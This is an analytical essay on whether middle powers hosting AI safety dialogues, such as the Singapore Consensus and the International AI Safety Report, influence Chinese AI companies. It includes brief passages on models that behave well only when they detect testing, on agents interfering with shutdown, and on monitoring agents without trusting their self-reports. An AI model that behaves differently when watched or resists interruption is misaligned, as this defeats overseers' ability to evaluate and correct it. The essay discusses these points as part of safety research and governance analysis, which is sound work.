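# Can Singapore, Britain, Canada and Korea influence Chinese AI companies by hosting scientific dialogues?

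## The host countries, the Chinese companies and what would count as influence

Singapore, Britain, Canada and South Korea do not build the most powerful AI systems, but all four host, fund or help run meetings and joint reports in which Chinese and Western scientists discuss how to keep those systems safe. Singapore brought scientists together in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on a list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies announced voluntary safety pledges. These efforts do not by themselves show that any Chinese AI company has changed its practices, and the hosts may have gained little more than access to Chinese academics.

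### Middle powers and the three tracks

Political scientists call such states middle powers, but have never agreed on how to define them. Some rank countries by economic output, while others look for a habit of mediating and working through international bodies. For AI, the useful definition is a state other than the United States or China that has diplomatic, scientific or market weight. Britain fits this definition, although most lists count it as a great power because of its nuclear weapons and permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, is also based in London, but its owner is American. The four countries' role is to convene meetings. They host or fund a meeting, or run its secretariat, and have no authority over the people who attend.

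Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as those the United States and China have held on AI. Track II talks include only private experts. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes them as informal and unofficial contacts between private citizens. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some officials join. People further from government can usually speak more freely but promise less.

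Track II dialogues developed as a way to reach governments. Experts talked, went home and briefed officials. With AI, companies are responsible for much of the conduct at issue, so a Chinese professor who is persuaded at a meeting still has to persuade someone at a company, or an official who can give that company orders.

A state without leading developers might host scientific dialogues partly because developing its own frontier models is so expensive. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies around $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's write-up of an interview with him. Any of these countries could afford to host a conference. The Atlas Institute (2025) argues that middle powers cannot match the two superpowers in computing or data, but that some may become hubs where others meet.

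Many others also host international AI meetings, though. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts that, within about six weeks in summer 2026, the G7 brought AI executives together with its leaders in France and the UN gathered its 193 member states in Geneva. Chinese companies also have an international stage at home. China's annual AI conference in Shanghai draws more than 1,000 Chinese technology firms, and on the eve of the 2026 conference China and representatives of 29 other countries signed an agreement to set up an AI cooperation organisation in the city, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country*.

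### The Chinese developers in late 2026

The American frontier is largely a contest among three companies, while China has dozens that train their own models, as Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The Chinese companies have varied origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) were internet giants before they trained large models. MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime and StepFun also have their own model families. Xiaomi, which makes consumer products, released its first MiMo models only in 2025. Within a year, they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access many different models.

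Rankings among these companies change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can download their parameters and run them, so the developers cannot control later use. Seven of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

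It is fair to say that Chinese models are a few months behind the leading American ones, but the size of the gap depends on who measures it and how. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates about 4.4 months.

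Chinese models tend to trail further behind on tests that their developers cannot see in advance. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks that included unpublished ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found the same pattern across Chinese models, which were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports his explanation that Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

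By late 2026 the gap was probably widening again. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index on which Kimi K3 had ranked third, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports those scores and suggests a lag of up to nine months, which it attributes to tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The nine-month figure deserves some caution because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and because the article generalises an Epoch finding that covers only hacking-related tasks in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports contrary evidence from October,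 when Bloomberg Intelligence found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash within 3% of Anthropic's model on the LiveBench benchmark, although a gap in score does not translate directly into months.

These figures can only place the gap at roughly four to nine months. That is small enough for Chinese companies' safety practices to matter abroad, but those practices are hard to influence for two reasons. There are many companies, and a host that persuades Zhipu still has to persuade ByteDance. There can also be little time to act. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). If a scientist in Singapore or London wanted Moonshot to guard against dangerous uses of the model, Moonshot had to do most of that work before 27 July.

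### Access, persuasion and leverage

People who discuss these meetings often use "influence" for things that ought to stay apart.

Access is the chance to talk to someone. In March 2024 a dialogue in Beijing brought Western and Chinese AI scientists together to discuss "red lines", meaning things AI developers should never do. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) treats it as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete. The dialogue is good evidence of that, but it doesn't show whether any company behaved differently afterwards.

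Persuasion changes what someone does by changing what they believe. Chatham House cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientific assessments governments use in making policy. The panel cannot punish a government that ignores it. A company can respond to evidence in the same way. Guest and Williams suggest that experts compare notes on tests for dangerous capabilities, on outside audits and on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It would count as persuasion if a Chinese developer commissioned its first outside audit because its head of safety had heard a good account of one.

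Leverage is the ability to change what a company does by granting or withholding something it wants. Earlier in 2026, a realistic clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, made with ByteDance's video generator Seedance, spread widely online. Gul recounts that major film studios threatened legal action and ByteDance paused the product's global rollout. The studios had leverage because they could make the foreign launch expensive, whether or not ByteDance agreed with them about copyright.

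Hosting a dialogue that any company can attend gives a host access to the companies and perhaps a chance to persuade them. The host could also gain leverage by attaching a condition to the invitation, such as requiring a published safety policy, if companies wanted to attend badly enough.

### A four-link test

For a meeting to affect a Chinese company directly, the company must take part and accept a text, the text must reach the people who decide on training and release, and the company must then do something it would not otherwise have done. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

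| Link | What would show it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | A list that names an employee together with the employer, or a company statement that it sent someone | A professor with past ties to the company |
| Acceptance | A signature in the company's name, or an endorsement from someone who can speak for it | An employee who signs in a personal capacity |
| Transmission | A company safety policy that cites the text or adopts its terms, an executive's account of using it, or a regulator's rule that carries the same terms to the company | Press coverage or a Chinese translation |
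| Changed conduct | A dated change in testing, security or release that matches the text and has no better explanation | A change that merely comes after the meeting |

A scientist's signature does not establish any of the four for a company. A university professor who attends a dialogue signs only for themselves and has no say over when a company releases a model. The case is less clear-cut where a university and a company overlap. Zhipu's roots in Tsinghua make it quite plausible that ideas pass from one to the other. This is a reason to look for transmission, but it doesn't show that any has occurred.

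Guest and Williams noted in May 2024 that the statement from the Beijing dialogue had some corporate signatories. Many such statements have none. The signatories may not have bound their employers, though. Guest and Williams also write that companies might stay away altogether because they fear their staff will reveal what they have achieved internally. A company's absence therefore doesn't necessarily mean it is indifferent to safety.

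Changed conduct is the hardest link to prove, because companies often change course for other reasons. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu pushed back its release calendar in late 2026 because it had less access to advanced chips. An observer who knew only that Zhipu had slowed down some months after a safety meeting might have credited the meeting. Alibaba kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private and offered the model only through its own service, which a worried safety researcher might have asked for, but a company short of revenue might also do. Seedance's pause also looks like caution, but it followed a threat from lawyers. Better evidence would be a change as specific as the text, such as a new test for a risk the text names, made by companies that took part and not by similar companies that stayed away.

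A text could also reach a company indirectly, through a Chinese regulator or industry body, even if nobody from the company attended or signed. In that case, missing evidence of participation and acceptance would be weaker evidence against influence than it seems, and anyone claiming influence would have to show that officials took the idea from the meeting.

### Neutral ground, or nothing to withhold

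Supporters of hosting start from distrust between the two leading powers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a comparison of South Korea, Singapore and India, sets out the argument that when great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, a technically competent state with a good reputation can mediate between them, certify claims and translate between their rules. The Oslo Accords of 1993 offer some encouragement. An unofficial initiative by a Norwegian scholar led to that agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, even though Norway had little power to compel either side.

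But the participants in the Oslo talks had a line to leaders who could sign an agreement. A computer scientist at a Chinese university may have no comparable line to the people who run Moonshot. Moreover, *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes influence over how governments manage AI, which would take further steps to affect a company's release decisions. Chatham House is sympathetic to scientific exchanges but says their potential depends on whether their findings get into policy.

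Sceptics start with what a host can withhold. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete in integrating frontier AI into their own governments and economies, and Leicht adds in *What AI Summits Are For* that they need "hard leverage". According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one speaker at a Canadian event in mid-2026 admitted that "We don't have the right chips right now" and wanted a coalition of middle powers to acquire them. By contrast, in June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. None of the four hosts has that kind of power over a developer in Beijing, and a model is hard to withdraw once its weights are public.

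The host countries may still have something to withhold. Chinese developers want foreign customers, and Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that worries about data security have kept Zhipu's GLM-5.2 out of many American firms, particularly in banking and other regulated industries. If similar worries hold back buyers elsewhere, a government that could credibly vouch for a model would have something to offer its developer. In separate work on middle powers, Chatham House describes a slower route, in which a country makes itself indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, such as specialised chip fabrication. Both would be leverage in the full sense, and a country could pursue either without hosting a scientific dialogue.

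The two expectations conflict less than they appear to, and both could be right. Neutral ground is mainly a reason to expect Chinese participants to come and perhaps sign a statement. But because the hosts have nothing to withhold, there is reason to doubt that a company will then do what it would rather not. Persuasion could still work where a safety measure is easy to adopt or serves the company's own interests. The sceptics' case would be weaker if a Chinese developer adopted a burdensome safeguard that it could trace to one of these statements, with no regulator or customer asking for it.

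## Singapore's 2025 and 2026 meetings: who took part and what they agreed

Singapore's meetings are a good test of participation and acceptance because the contributors to both are publicly listed with their employers. The first, held on 26 April 2025 as part of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. The second, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. Each meeting produced a version of the Singapore Consensus. The organisers describe the first version, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), as a living document and still welcome comments on it. The second, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), came out in July 2026 with a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

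### Chinese contributors by employer

In 2025, fifteen contributors worked for organisations in mainland China, none of them commercial developers. More than half came from Tsinghua University, and the others came from research institutes and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

A year later the total had risen to 22. Four large companies had one contributor each: Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the payments company Ant Group. Two people came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body that tests products and drafts industry guidance. RealAI, a smaller company specialising in AI security, had one.

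| Employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 8 | 3 |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 2 | 5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 | 0 |
| Beijing Academy of AI | 1 | 0 |
| Fudan University, Zhejiang University, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | 0 | 3 |
| Concordia AI | 2 | 4 |
| CAICT | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei | 0 | 4 |
| RealAI | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent | 0 | 0 |
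| Total | 15 | 22 |

These counts go by employer rather than nationality, and include committee members, writers and secretariat staff.

The 2025 list included 11 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, while the Chinese participants were almost all academics and institute researchers. Within 13 months, company representation had become much more balanced. The 2026 list included six people from five of those six companies and four from the large Chinese companies.

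Neither list has anyone under DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax or Tencent. Their absence matters because the first three make some of China's best-known open-weight models. It doesn't quite prove that the companies stayed away, since the 2026 list covers participants who contributed to the text, and someone could have attended without commenting.

### What the company contributors do

A participant from a company on the list could be a researcher who trains its models, an engineer who drafts technical standards or someone who deals with governments. A host trying to change how the company tests or releases models would have more success with some of these people than with others.

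The 2025 participant page (SCAI, 2025) gives job titles. One of OpenAI's two participants was Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. If a discussion in Singapore changed his mind about a safeguard, he was in a position to act on it.

The 2026 list has no job titles, but Alibaba's contributor, Liu Dapeng, probably works on standards. The companion report cites a draft internet standard for controlling what AI agents may do, which Alibaba wrote with the American companies Cisco and Okta. The draft's first author is a "D. Liu", very likely the same person. If so, he would be well placed to get a shared protocol into Alibaba's products, but would probably have less say in whether the company publishes the weights of its next model.

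The other three are Sunny Yuqing Sun of ByteDance, Yang Xiaofang of Ant Group and Xiao Yajun of Huawei. The list doesn't show whether any of them works on frontier models, and Sun is not credited on the ByteDance security paper that the companion report cites. So the 2026 list shows that four Chinese companies took part, but only in the sense that each had a named employee involved. It provides little evidence about whether those employees could carry anything back to the people who decide on training and release.

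### Concordia AI and the steering committee

More people from Chinese institutions also helped run the process in 2026. The 2025 planning committee had eight members, two of them from Chinese institutions, both at Tsinghua. The 2026 steering committee had 14 members, five of them from Chinese institutions: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI.

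No developer, Chinese or American, had its own seat on the committee. American companies had something close to one, because the members included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading American developers set up to work on safety. Chinese developers had no equivalent.

Concordia AI's role grew the most. Two of its staff contributed in 2025. In 2026, Tse sat on the committee, Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers, Kwan Yee Ng helped coordinate the writing, and Ng and Jonathan Lee worked in the seven-person secretariat. Four of the other five came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singaporean agency behind the meeting, and one came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

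The relationship had been building for about a year. Concordia published a study of Singapore's AI safety work in July 2025. Tse and IMDA's Vanessa Wilfred were on the panel at an event where Concordia presented the study, according to the event page *AI Governance in Singapore*. In January 2026, four months before the second meeting, Concordia hosted a session in Singapore with IMDA's support. The session's programme, listed in SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*, included Shanghai AI Lab's framework for managing frontier model risks.

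No public account shows who invited the Chinese companies. Concordia may have brought them in, since it had contacts on both sides and the companies attended in the same year that it took on a larger role. But other explanations are plausible. For example, the 2026 meeting added AI agents to its agenda, which gave companies that sell agent products a commercial reason to attend.

### How the text was written

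Both versions of the Consensus went through much the same process:

1. The organisers prepared a draft from existing work. In 2025 the planning committee started from the International AI Safety Report and from research agendas by bodies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Britain's AI safety institute. In 2026 the writers updated the 2025 text.
2. They sent the draft to every participant. In 2026 it also went to the steering committee.
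3. Participants commented in writing and in person.
4. The writers revised the text over several rounds, looking for points on which researchers broadly agreed.

The companion report went through a similar review, with additional outside experts.

This is a sensible way to write a survey of research priorities, but not to get a commitment from a company. Participants could object to a passage, and the writers could soften or drop it, but the process included no vote and no sign-off by employers. Participants could also let a paragraph they disagreed with pass, since it didn't oblige them to do anything.

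A note beside the contributors' names in the 2025 text says that they gave their views as individuals, and that these do not necessarily reflect the views of their organisations. Singapore AISI likewise describes the 2026 text as a synthesis of broad consensus among researchers. Alibaba's name on the 2026 list therefore shows that an Alibaba employee took part, not that the company accepted anything.

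Companies may still have influenced the document through their contributors. For example, a ByteDance employee who thought a proposed test was impractical could have objected and got the wording changed.

### Agreement about research

Both versions cover technical safety research but not policy research. The 2025 version sorts that research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds a fourth, societal resilience, on the grounds that growing misuse shows prevention alone is not enough.

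The 2026 priorities bear directly on Chinese developers. The writers put open-weight models between three and 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, and make the safety of open-weight models one of their main concerns. Their particular worry is that users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. The Consensus sets out several lines of research on the problem:

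- Before release, testers could deliberately retrain a model for harmful purposes, to find out how dangerous it would become in the wrong hands.
- Developers could filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The writers regard this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out afterwards.
- Researchers could look for ways to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that nobody can easily put it back.

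A Chinese developer that took this list seriously would have a lot to do before its next release. But agreeing that pre-release testing deserves more research does not commit a developer to testing its models. Moonshot could accept every item and still publish the weights of its next model ten days after launch, as it planned to do with Kimi K3.

On sexual abuse imagery, the paper describes the science as already fairly mature and company adoption as the main obstacle. More generally, Singapore AISI acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This is close to the sceptics' argument. If the main obstacle is that companies don't use the methods they already have, a shared list of research priorities doesn't remove it.

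The best reply is that research can reduce what developers give up for safety. A developer that wants to release an open-weight model safely may have to weaken it, delay it or keep some of it private. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, companies might adopt it without any pressure. Singapore would then have influenced Chinese companies by helping to steer scientists towards the problem, even if no company employee ever read the Consensus. But this would take years, and it would be very hard to prove that a meeting had contributed.

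### Areas of mutual interest

Competitors can agree on these priorities partly because the organisers looked for subjects where agreement would require little sacrifice. They call these "areas of mutual interest", an idea taken from work by Ben Bucknall, an Oxford researcher who contributed in 2026, and his colleagues. The 2025 version defines them as research results and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. The more modest 2026 definition covers work on which developers can collaborate at minimal risk to themselves. Both versions compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety.

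Suppose ByteDance finds a better way to tell when a model is behaving well because it has noticed it is being tested. ByteDance would probably lose very few customers by publishing the method. Publishing it might also help Alibaba or OpenAI avoid a serious accident, which would benefit ByteDance because a public backlash against AI after such an accident would hurt the whole industry. ByteDance doesn't need to trust its competitors, since it can gain from publishing even if they publish nothing in return.

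An agreement to delay a dangerous model is different, because a company that delays loses customers to any competitor that doesn't. Each company would want proof that the others were complying, and probably a penalty if they weren't. This would require inspectors and somebody with authority over the companies, and Singapore can't provide either.

The organisers chose a subject that rivals can discuss without enforcement, and the resulting agreement is not enforced. I don't think this counts against their choice, because a meeting on whether to delay models would probably have attracted fewer companies and produced no agreed text. But agreement in Singapore is weak evidence of how a company will behave when safety requires it to give something up, because the meetings mostly left out subjects that called for such sacrifices.

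Some areas of mutual interest are also harder to act on than they first appear. The Consensus gives the example of risk thresholds, meaning levels of danger at which a developer should act. Two companies can easily share their thresholds, but acting on one is much harder when a model crosses it shortly before launch. The 2026 version also includes research into hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove that they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. That could eventually make harder agreements possible, but companies or states would first have to make the commitments.

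### The companion report on AI agents

The companion report comes closer than the rest of the 2026 text to what companies do. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, with practical guidance for companies that build agents, deploy them or run the cloud services they rely on. Its examples include six Chinese companies.

The writers used company documents, research papers and risk frameworks to identify practices developers already used, and laws, standards and government guidance to identify what authorities required or recommended. They counted it as a sign of convergence when the same practice appeared independently in several sources. They also circulated drafts to participants and other experts, but most of the evidence they cite about companies is public.

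| Principle | What it asks for | Chinese companies among the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its current task requires | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent |
| Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted, and on whose behalf | Alibaba |
| Auditability | Keep records from which people can reconstruct what it did | Alibaba |
| Validated deployment | Test it against set criteria before release | None |
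| Adversarial resilience | Withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Tencent |
| Multi-agent stability | Stop failures from spreading between agents | Tencent |
| Runtime assurance | Check that it still behaves as it did in testing | ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu |
| Interruptibility | Let people pause, stop or reverse its actions | Huawei |
| Legibility | Let people understand how it reached a decision | Alibaba |
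| Human oversight | Bring in a person for the decisions that need one | None |

Three of the six companies (DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu) had no contributor on the 2026 list. A company can therefore appear as an example of good practice without having been involved in the meeting.

The two principles without a Chinese company example are validated deployment, which concerns whether an agent is ready for release, and human oversight, which concerns when a person has to approve what it does. For both, the company examples come from American firms such as Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. This may only reflect which documents were found, so it does not show that Chinese companies neglect either principle. But the companion report offers no evidence about Chinese practice on release decisions, where outside influence would matter most.

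**Alibaba Cloud's agent identity service.** An AI agent that books travel or edits a company's database needs credentials, such as passwords or digital keys. If it uses its owner's, people can't easily tell afterwards which of them did what, and an attacker who hijacks the agent may get access to everything the owner can reach. Alibaba Cloud sells a service that manages an agent's identity from prototype to deployment, protects its credentials and controls its access to Alibaba's services and those of other companies. It also logs each time a credential is created, changed or retrieved. Google Cloud offers a comparable service, which ties an agent's identity to the environment where it runs so that a thief can't use the credentials elsewhere.

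Business customers would want these features even if nobody had met in Singapore. Alibaba and Google sell to similar customers and have to solve similar problems, which is enough to explain why their products look alike.

AI agents often write and run their own code, and a sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that limits the damage if that code goes wrong. DeepSeek's description of V4 includes a platform that manages many sandboxes at once and lets the company adjust how strictly each is isolated, according to the task and the security it needs. This is a useful safety measure, but it is also ordinary engineering for a company that wants to run large numbers of agents. The second meeting can't have led DeepSeek to add it, because the company had previewed V4 in April 2026, a few weeks before the meeting.

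On 30 March 2026, CAICT and Tencent Cloud published guidelines that called on organisations to set basic security rules, including limits on permissions, before deploying agents like OpenClaw. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, had spread very quickly earlier that year. Such an agent can have the same permissions as the person who installed it, so an attacker who takes it over may take over the whole machine.

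The only documented movement of ideas in this case is from China to Singapore. A state body with two contributors on the Singapore list worked with a major Chinese developer on guidelines that match one of the ten principles. That overlap makes this case look the most like influence at first, but the guidelines came out seven weeks before the meeting and responded to a problem that Chinese users already had. The Singapore contributors then used them as an example.

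### Convergence without influence

If companies adopted these practices independently, as the companion report maintains, the practices can't be evidence that the meetings changed the companies. The report doesn't claim that they are. It describes its findings as exploratory and warns that convergence on agents is weaker than in more established areas of AI risk.

It is hard to tell from published documents whether companies arrived at the same principle independently. Huawei forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the controls that let a user go back or close a program. In its guidance paper, OpenAI likewise holds that an agent should be unable to interfere with a user's attempt to shut it down. Huawei's engineers may have come up with the rule themselves or read OpenAI's paper. Many of the principles also come from ordinary computer security, where engineers were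 limiting permissions and keeping logs long before AI agents existed.

Chinese and American companies also have more direct ways of learning from each other than a conference. Tencent has analysed security weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a method Anthropic developed for connecting agents to other software. An even better example is the draft standard that Alibaba wrote with two American companies, Cisco and Okta, in the companies' own names, for submission to an international standards body. Neither version of the Singapore Consensus has anything comparable from a Chinese developer.

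The companion report cites a risk management framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab under three of the ten principles. Concordia also supplied one of the lead writers and part of the secretariat, and the head of Shanghai AI Lab sat on the steering committee. The framework is therefore not independent confirmation that Chinese companies have converged on those practices, although there is nothing improper about experts citing their own work and it may well be among the best Chinese sources available.

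The principles also leave out much of what worries people about frontier AI. The companion report covers agents that malfunction or that someone attacks or misuses. It expressly excludes agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals, and it mostly sets aside risks from the underlying model. A Chinese company could follow all ten principles and still release a model that gives dangerous help with biology.

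The companion report could still have an effect later. Its guidance is specific enough to compare with products. For example, it recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning and monitor agents without depending on what they report about themselves. If Alibaba or ByteDance made several such changes after July 2026 and cited the report, that would be decent evidence of influence. By early October, only about three months had passed, which is too soon to expect much.

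### What Singapore hopes to gain, and what attendance costs

At the 2026 meeting, Singapore's minister for digital development and information accepted that countries like hers may never control the frontier of AI development (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). But she argued that smaller countries can work together, and that "together they can influence international norms, standards and expectations". She asked companies to take responsibility for the effects of their products and to be open about their systems' capabilities and safeguards.

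These were requests, and Teo attached no penalty to ignoring them. She did mention offers of funding for the research that the Consensus prioritises, which would give Singapore's organisers more to offer than a list of priorities. But research grants matter much more to a university laboratory than to Alibaba or ByteDance, so if the money has an effect, it will probably be on what academics study, at least at first.

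Teo recounted talking that morning with Max Tegmark, the physicist who sat on both organising committees and is now listed under the Future of Life Institute, about how timely the work begun a year earlier had turned out to be. Their conversation suggests an argument for having a forum ready before governments and companies become interested, because by then it may be too late to build one. Four large Chinese companies joined in the second year, which fits that argument quite well.

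Others make a broader claim for the Consensus. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records that Eileen Donahoe, introducing a panel discussion, called it a meaningful contribution by countries that don't control frontier AI. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes it as a powerful tool for developers as well as governments. Neither gives an example of a Chinese developer that has used it. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) gives a more modest purpose, which the meetings have achieved: updating research priorities and advancing global collaboration.

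Teo also wants Singapore to be an AI hub that attracts companies and researchers because people trust it, and she described safety as part of what the country offers. A meeting attended by Bengio, OpenAI and Alibaba helps Singapore become that hub even if Alibaba changes nothing.

A sceptic could reply that attending takes little effort for a large company. Alibaba had to send only one employee to a hotel on Sentosa, a resort island in Singapore, for a few days. It could then hear what worried its competitors, meet officials from a country where it does business and appear in a document about responsible AI. A company would attend on those terms whether it cared a great deal about safety or only about its reputation, so attendance is weak evidence that a company cares about safety.

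Attending also has drawbacks for a Chinese company, which risks leaks and may have to consider how its government will view the trip. These drawbacks could help explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot were missing from the list, although smaller companies may have had nobody to spare. The reply is also a stronger objection to treating attendance as evidence of commitment than to treating it as a chance for persuasion. An employee who came for the sake of her company's reputation could still hear a good argument about open-weight testing and share it with her colleagues.

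## Britain and the International AI Safety Report

Singapore's organisers wrote their text around meetings, where an Alibaba employee could object to a sentence in person. Britain has put more of its effort into a document, the International AI Safety Report. The report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and has since come out in an interim version and two full editions. None of the listed writers works for a Chinese company, so if the report influences Chinese companies, it probably does so through people who read it or hear about it.

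### Chinese attendance at Bletchley Park

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees updated on the eve of the summit, includes five from China: the Chinese government, Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI. Alibaba and Tencent were two of the 40 companies and industry organisations listed. Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are not on the list.

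Because the list covers only confirmed attendees, it can't show whether Britain invited other Chinese companies that declined. It also names no individuals.

China's government went further than its companies by signing the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries. Xu's *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that the signatories recognised potentially catastrophic risks and agreed to cooperate on research and risk assessment. The declaration was an agreement between countries, so it did not commit Alibaba or Tencent to anything.

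Beijing has been less consistent about later summits. It did not sign the Seoul declaration in May 2024 but did sign the Paris one in February 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. But Beijing has had a place on the advisory panel for every edition of the scientific report.

### Who decides what the report contains

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a shared scientific report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

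The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original rules, and later editions have kept much the same structure:

- **The chair** decides the scope, appoints the writers and has the final say on the wording.
- **The writers** draft the text and decide which comments to take up.
- **The Expert Advisory Panel** comments on drafts. Governments nominate its members, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. If members can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.
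- **Senior advisers**, whom the chair appoints, guide the writers and review a draft.
- **Outside reviewers** from companies and civil society comment on the same draft.

The report must stay neutral and make no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition adds that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy.

Governments therefore approve nothing, though about 30 of them nominate panel members. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the final report of the UN's own scientific panel and be able to amend its language by a two-thirds majority. The Initiative suggested this would encourage political buy-in.

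Britain's approach protects the science but somewhat weakens buy-in from governments. If China's nominee dislikes a passage on open-weight models, he can record his disagreement but cannot have the passage removed. Because China never approved the passage, however, no Chinese official has to defend it at home.

### The four Chinese participants

Four people from mainland Chinese institutions have held named roles, and none of them works for an AI developer.

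China's nominee is Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on a national committee on AI governance, according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). He probably has the best access to Chinese officials of the four, but as a panel member he can only comment on the text.

Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers to the report. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Both helped Bengio start a separate series of dialogues among scientists, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Bengio chose them himself, so their presence is evidence of his contacts rather than of Chinese government support.

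Of the four, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helps write the report. She was in the writing group for the interim version and both full editions.

| Role | Interim version, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government nominee | Yi Zeng | Yi Zeng | China listed, but no name given |
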